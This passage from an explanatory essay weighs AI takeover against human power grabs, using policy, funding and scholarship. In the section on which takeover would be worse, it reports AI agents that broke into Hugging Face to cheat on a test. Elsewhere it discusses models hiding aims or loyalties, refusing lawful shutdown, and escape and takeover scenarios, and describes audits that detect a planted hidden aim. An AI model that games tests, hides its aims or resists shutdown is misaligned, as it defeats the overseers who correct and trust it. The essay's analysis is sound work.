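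The analyst worked in AI governance and felt closer to AI safety than to AI ethics, so probably welcomed the conclusion. The calculation also assumes that nothing except general interest in AI influenced both kinds of search. A popular documentary covering both extinction and bias would violate that assumption.

Grants to the best-known ethics organisations grew after the extinction statement. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or $114,000 a year. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Ford's support for Gebru's institute, DAIR, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms and public benefits.

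These grants make a sudden collapse in funding implausible, but they might have been larger if nobody had talked about extinction, and smaller organisations may have done worse. Money spent on AI safety might not otherwise have gone to near-term AI harms. Open Philanthropy has also spent heavily on global health, so if it had ignored AI, it might have bought more malaria nets rather than paid for audits of lending software.

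### Laws on catastrophe and discrimination

Buolamwini warned in 2023 that putting hypothetical dangers above existing harms would shift legislative attention as well as money. The best evidence for her warning came that November at the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where three of the four round tables on risk dealt with misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control, and one with democracy, rights and fairness. The government said that other national and international bodies were already dealing with problems such as bias. In 2025 it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and left bias out of the institute's focus. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

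American policy in the same period suggests the opposite. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 made developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests to the government, and told agencies to address discrimination by algorithms in housing, federal benefits and hiring by federal contractors. President Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025, which set back both causes. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who had once accepted the distraction argument, said in 2025 that he had been wrong. He thought the safety and ethics camps had often benefited from each other's influence since the order, though they were generally unwilling to work together.

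A more recent test is California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful "frontier" models that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. Large developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and report serious safety incidents to the state. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It also protects certain employees who report such dangers, but an engineer who reported that a model rejected Black job applicants would have to rely on other laws for protection.

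Two days later, rules against discrimination by hiring software took effect in the same state. California's Civil Rights Council had written them under existing employment law. They clarify that employers can be liable when an automated system discriminates and require them to keep the system's records for four years. SB 53, the law on catastrophic risk, neither replaced nor weakened these rules.

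Workers lost another bill that autumn when Newsom vetoed SB 7 on 13 October. It would have stopped employers from relying on software alone to discipline or fire people. Newsom said the bill was too broad and that the state's new privacy rules already covered some of the same ground. He had just signed SB 53, a law on catastrophic risk, and may have felt he had done enough about AI. But the California Chamber of Commerce had opposed both bills, which suggests that business lobbying was a more serious obstacle for SB 7 than competition from SB 53.

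California has a full-time legislature with the staff to handle dozens of AI bills in one session. Concern about one kind of risk is more likely to crowd out the other in states whose legislators meet for only a few months and may have time for just one AI bill.

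## Whether elite power and AI takeover are one danger or two

A legislature with time for only one AI bill could address elite power and AI takeover together if they were the same danger, or if the same rules worked against both. The two could be related in four ways, and more than one can be true at once. They may share causes, one may lead to the other, or a remedy for one may make the other worse. They may also be hard to tell apart, if people lose influence so gradually that nobody can say who took it.

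### Shared causes

Hadshar points out that some of the dynamics that could let AI systems seize power could also let the people controlling those systems do so. The clearest example is fast automation. If AI did most AI research, a company's models might improve faster than its staff could test them, which would make an AI takeover more likely, and faster than legislators could respond, which would make it easier for the people controlling the models to seize power.

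Secrecy contributes to both dangers too. A model secretly loyal to an executive and a model with hidden aims of its own would look much the same to an outsider, since both would behave well in tests and differently later. Companies already use some models internally without releasing them, and outsiders can't check these models if they don't know about them.

A wide lead for one developer makes a power grab easier, because no rival has systems good enough to resist. But it also gives the developer more time for safety tests, since a company that is two years ahead can spend a year on them and still be ahead. A wide lead therefore increases the risk of AI takeover only if the leader uses it to go faster.

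Even where elite power and AI takeover have the same causes, they may need different remedies. Smoking causes both lung cancer and heart disease, and quitting helps prevent both, but the two diseases need different treatments.

### How one could lead to the other

Fear of a rival's power can start an AI race. In a September 2017 email that later came out in a lawsuit, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, two of OpenAI's founders, told Elon Musk that OpenAI was meant to avoid an "AGI dictatorship" (AGI is AI that matches people at most mental work). They acknowledged Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind would create one, and objected to an arrangement that could have let Musk do the same. Musk later founded a competing company, xAI, so people who feared concentrated power ended up racing one another. A race gives every company a reason to cut its safety tests short, though the email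 doesn't prove that any of them did.

Someone who seizes power may also lose control of the force that helped him. In the 1240s the Egyptian sultan al-Salih Ayyub built up a corps of enslaved soldiers, the Mamluks, whom he trusted more than his other troops. In 1250, months after his death, they killed his son and heir, and Mamluks ruled Egypt until 1517. A dictator with an army of AI systems would run a similar risk, and he would have dismissed the human soldiers who might have helped him regain control. He would also have built the systems in secret, with few people checking them for faults.

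If power grabs often led to AI takeovers, preventing power grabs would also prevent some takeovers. For example, if the chance of a power grab were 5% and one in five led to an AI takeover, stopping all power grabs would lower the risk of takeover by one percentage point.

### When obedient AI helps a usurper

The two dangers pull apart over obedience. Research that makes AI more obedient reduces the risk of a takeover but may make a power grab easier, since plotters need systems that follow orders. A simple formula shows when the total falls:

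total risk = (1 − q) × t + q × g

Here q is the chance that the most powerful systems reliably obey their owners, t is the chance of a takeover if they don't, and g is the chance of a power grab if they do. If t is 10% and research raises q from 70% to 90%, the combined risk of a takeover or power grab falls from 6.5% to 5.5% when g is 5%, but rises from 13.5% to 14.5% when g is 15%. More obedience lowers the combined risk only when t is larger than g.

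The formula assumes that systems obey their owners either completely or not at all. Developers could instead train them to refuse illegal orders from anyone, which would lower g. But such a system might wrongly judge a lawful shutdown order illegal and refuse it. Developers could train systems to obey all shutdown orders, but then a plotter could switch off every system that refused to help him and keep the rest.

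### Losing influence without a villain

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose control without a coup or a machine rebellion. It starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these institutions, like rulers, depend on people's work. About 60% of US national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, so the economy consists largely of people making things for other people.

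If AI did the work better and more cheaply, institutions would no longer depend on people, and people would lose much of their ability to steer them. Some institutions already profit from harming people, as tobacco companies did for decades, and AI could help them do so more efficiently. Companies that no longer needed workers could also use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and the new laws would make them richer still. In the end, people might have so few resources that they couldn't feed themselves.

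Culture could change in the same way. Ideas have always needed people to hold and spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to die out with them. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI systems could keep such an ideology going by themselves.

None of this requires anyone to want power. A manager automates because a competitor has, and a minister relies on an AI adviser because its drafts are better. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, told Wiblin in an August 2025 interview that citizens who couldn't contribute economically would become a liability to their country. He said millions of them might campaign full-time for a larger share of AI's output, and governments that restricted civil liberties could then gain an advantage over those that didn't.

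Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. For the relative kind, they give the example of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever but whose cultures remain marginal in the states around them. Relative disempowerment could become absolute. Suppose the economy grows tenfold while the share of spending that people control falls from 100% to 20%. People are twice as rich as before, but AI-run businesses outspend them four to one. If those businesses want land and electricity, they could push prices up faster than people's incomes rise.

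*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that the most convincing versions of this story involve one of the two familiar dangers. In the example, somebody must control the other 80% of spending. Either the businesses obey their shareholders, in which case power has become concentrated among a few people, or they don't, and the AI systems are pursuing their own aims. On this view, gradual disempowerment is a useful way of thinking about both dangers but isn't a separate danger.

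The best answer to this objection is that competition can force owners to do what none of them wants. Five freight companies might all prefer to keep human dispatchers, but once one automates and cuts prices, the others have to follow. Governments can often solve such problems with a law that binds every company. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to become less willing to do so as they stop needing citizens' taxes, and no world government can bind competing countries. So the objection works well against scenarios involving a single country with a functioning government, but less well against those involving rival states.

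Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that the theory ignores resistance. People act on what they expect, he says, just as depositors who expect a sound bank to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. If people expect AI to make them powerless, they may organise against it long before it does. He thinks the worst disruption could come from this conflict, which he calls a social singularity. The calls in 2026 for a slower pace fit his argument. But he goes too far in saying that the theory leaves out forces that could slow the process. Kulveit and colleagues consider using the state to restrain companies and fear that this would backfire. For example, if the government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, it would no longer depend on citizens for revenue, but they would depend on it for income.

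Nobody can reliably measure how strong the resistance would be, so estimates of the risk differ widely. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control after AGI arrives and die out as a result. The forecasting tournament's estimate for human extinction from AI by any route this century was roughly 3%.

### How present harms could add up to a catastrophe

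*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) separates existential risks by how the catastrophe unfolds. A decisive risk is the possibility of one abrupt event, such as a superintelligence taking over, that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. In an accumulative risk, many smaller harms weaken society until it suffers a shock that it might once have recovered from but no longer can.

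Her illustration is set in 2040. Fake videos have made people distrust all news, and constant surveillance has made them afraid to speak. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Then a cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people riot and regional conflicts grow into wars, while governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate. Elites, criminals and faulty software have all helped to cause the collapse, but nobody has seized control.

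Invented numbers can illustrate how present harms affect the risk. Suppose the chance of such a cyberattack is 10%. If a healthy society has a 1 in 10,000 chance of never recovering after one, the existential risk is 0.001%. If a divided and impoverished society has a 1 in 100 chance, the risk is 0.1%, a hundred times higher. Reducing unemployment and distrust would then help to prevent an existential catastrophe even if it didn't make a cyberattack less likely.

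Kasirzadeh considers it a mistake to treat social and existential risks as separate, and cites Hinton's remark about Gebru as an example. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise describes gradual loss of control as an unintended result of many systems acting at once. In its example, AI displaces so many workers that people can't afford what they need to survive. Much of the prevention therefore consists of meeting those needs, which would make unemployment benefits partly a safeguard against catastrophe.

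However, on the accumulative account, preventing present harms matters mainly because of the effect on people other than the victims. Robert Williams's arrest would count because it made people trust the police less, and a similar arrest that nobody heard about would hardly count. Kasirzadeh also accepts that not every social risk has existential implications. Campaigners against discrimination can use her argument, but it leaves out the injustice that many of them care about most.

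One objection she considers is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites Covid-19 as a local crisis that quickly became global. But Covid-19 is also evidence of resilience, since the world economy shrank by about 3% in 2020 and grew by about 6% the next year. She describes in detail how society could collapse, but gives much less reason to think that survivors could never rebuild.

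### Which takeover would be worse

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the Forethought report on coups, leans towards the view in the title of his piece *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), though he calls it a rough research note. He argues that evolution often rewarded people for being selfish or cruel, whereas developers train AI systems to be helpful and honest and can watch them much more closely than parents watch a child. He adds that people who seize power are likely to be worse than average, and that some would torture their enemies out of revenge or sadism, which an AI system would have less reason to do.

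But an AI system that takes over is not an average system either, because its training has clearly failed in some way. So even if AI systems have better values than humans on average, those that take over could have worse values than the humans who would. Suppose we score the values of 100 possible AI systems from 0 to 10, and 90 score 8 while ten score 0, for an average of 7.2. Of 100 possible human rulers, 60 score 6 and 40 score 3, for an average of 4.8. If only those with a score of 3 or less would seize power, the AI systems that did so would average 0 and the humans 3.

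Davidson accepts that this selection makes AI takeover look worse, but he thinks the effect is moderate because whether a system seizes power depends largely on whether it respects limits, and a system with good values could still lack that respect. If ten of the AI systems that score 8 also seized power because they thought they would govern well, the average score among AI systems that seize power would rise to 4, above the humans' 3.

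Replies to the LessWrong version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* raise the more basic problem that AI takeover seems more likely to cause extinction. Few people want everyone else dead, and even a cruel dictator usually wants subjects. As long as people survive, they might one day overthrow him or his successors. Another commenter answered that past tyrants needed other people's cooperation, but a ruler with AI servants and companions wouldn't, and he might kill most of humanity. That is possible, but humanity would still have a chance to recover if he left some survivors.

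Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that Davidson's view is right if AI is easy to align with human values and wrong if it is hard. He expected developers to rely more on automated training that rewards a system for completing tasks, which could produce much worse values than training it to be kind. Davidson had raised the same concern. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 makes that concern more serious, since the AI agents broke into another company mainly to cheat on a test. The agents showed no sign of hating anyone, but an indifferent system could also kill people who were in its way.

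### One government project or several companies

People must weigh one danger against the other most clearly when deciding whether to merge AI development into a single government-led project. Such a project would have no domestic rivals, so it could spend longer on safety tests, but it would also put the most powerful systems under one chain of command. In Hadshar's fictional scenario, the executives of one company take control of such a project from inside.

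Suppose merging the companies would halve the risk of AI takeover and triple the risk of a power grab. The table applies these effects to three people who start with different estimates. All the numbers are invented, and the totals assume that the two disasters can't both happen.

| Who is judging | Several companies: takeover + power grab | One project: takeover + power grab | Lower total |
|---|---|---|---|
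| Someone who mainly fears AI | 12% + 2% = 14% | 6% + 6% = 12% | One project |
| Someone who mainly fears elites | 4% + 6% = 10% | 2% + 18% = 20% | Several companies |
| Someone in between | 9% + 3% = 12% | 4.5% + 9% = 13.5% | Several companies |

The three people agree on the merger's effects but disagree on whether to support it. The merger lowers the total only for someone who thinks that, without it, a takeover is more than four times as likely as a power grab. People who expect officials to abuse their power will probably use numbers closer to the second row. That expectation may be one reason Black voters gave less support to government-led standards.

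The choice also depends on how bad each outcome is. If the person in between considers a takeover twice as bad as a power grab, the companies score 21 (9 × 2 + 3) and the single project scores 18 (4.5 × 2 + 9), so the project becomes the better choice. If the person who mainly fears AI accepts Davidson's view and counts a power grab as twice as bad as a takeover, the companies are the better choice, with a score of 16 against the project's 18.

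The design of the project could matter more than either judgement. If courts and legislators supervised it well enough that the risk of a power grab rose by only half, the merger would lower the total risk for anyone who thought a takeover was likelier than a power grab. But a foreign rival might keep the project racing, so that the merger cut the takeover risk by only a tenth. Even with the same supervision, the merger would then lower the total risk only for the person who mainly fears AI, and only from 14% to 13.8%.

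### Policies that help with both

Many other policies avoid this conflict.

| Policy | Effect on AI takeover | Effect on a power grab |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits of models | Can reveal hidden aims | Can reveal secret loyalties |
| Public reports of plans and incidents | Warn others about escapes and failures | Make unusual uses of AI harder to hide |
| Whistleblower protection | Lets staff report ignored dangers | Lets staff report a plot |
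| Limits on secret use inside companies | Keep untested systems out of important work | Stop a few people from having exclusive use |
| A single development project | Reduces racing | Puts one group in charge |
| Restricted access to the best models | Leaves fewer copies to steal or misuse | Widens the gap between insiders and everyone else |

The first four help against both dangers, while the last two reduce the risk of takeover but make a power grab easier.

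An experiment at Anthropic suggests that audits can work if auditors get enough access. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, but the fourth, which could talk to the model but couldn't examine its inner workings or training data, failed. A company that had planted a secret loyalty would have an incentive to give auditors only that much access, so the law would need to guarantee more. Hadshar considers such audits among the more promising remedies, along with stronger internal security, which makes it harder for one employee to tamper with a model.

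Laws written with one danger in mind can miss the other. Because California's SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident, its protection for employees might not cover an engineer who found that a model was quietly steering officials' decisions in its maker's favour. The law does require large developers to summarise for the state the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, so it covers some secret use.

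Restricting access is harder to get right. If a model could help terrorists design a pathogen, releasing it to everyone would be reckless. But if only its developer and the president can use it, nobody else can check their work or defend against them. Giving access to courts, opposition parties and independent researchers would reduce this imbalance, but each additional user raises the risk that someone steals or misuses the model.

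Governments can also centralise inspection without centralising development. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear plants in many countries without owning them. Kasirzadeh recommends central oversight of the most advanced AI, and separate bodies to watch for accumulating harms in areas such as finance. Inspectors could abuse their position too, but they would have far less power than a body that owned all the systems.

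Inspections alone would not prevent gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring people to make critical decisions, limiting the assets AI systems may own and taxing AI revenue. These rules would cost money, so companies would try to evade them, and countries that adopted them could fall behind those that didn't. The paper therefore describes limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps and says that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

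### Joint statements

The 2023 extinction statement named only extinction. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Its preamble listed extinction, loss of control, and losses of freedom and civil liberties, but didn't mention power grabs. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser, and Steve Bannon. People with very different politics can evidently support the same text. But the signatures of prominent people are weak evidence of what affected groups think.

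The institute's 2026 principles cover both dangers. One principle is that people must keep control of AI and be able to switch it off. Another is against monopolies and control "in a few hands", and against executives or officials making the big decisions alone. *AI Principles* (2026), a poll of 1,004 likely voters in February, tested the wording. Of those polled, 77% supported human control, while 11% preferred a statement in favour of more independent AI. Respondents favoured the principle on concentrated power by 69% to 16%. At least 46% of them therefore supported both principles (77 + 69 − 100).

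Pollsters didn't ask voters which danger was worse. Each question set a principle against an argument for faster or less regulated development, so the eight-point difference may only mean that voters found one of those arguments more persuasive. About 11% of the sample was Black, or roughly 110 people, too few for a useful comparison. Someone who supported both principles could still be undecided about a single government project, because it might help people keep control of AI while giving that control to very few of them.
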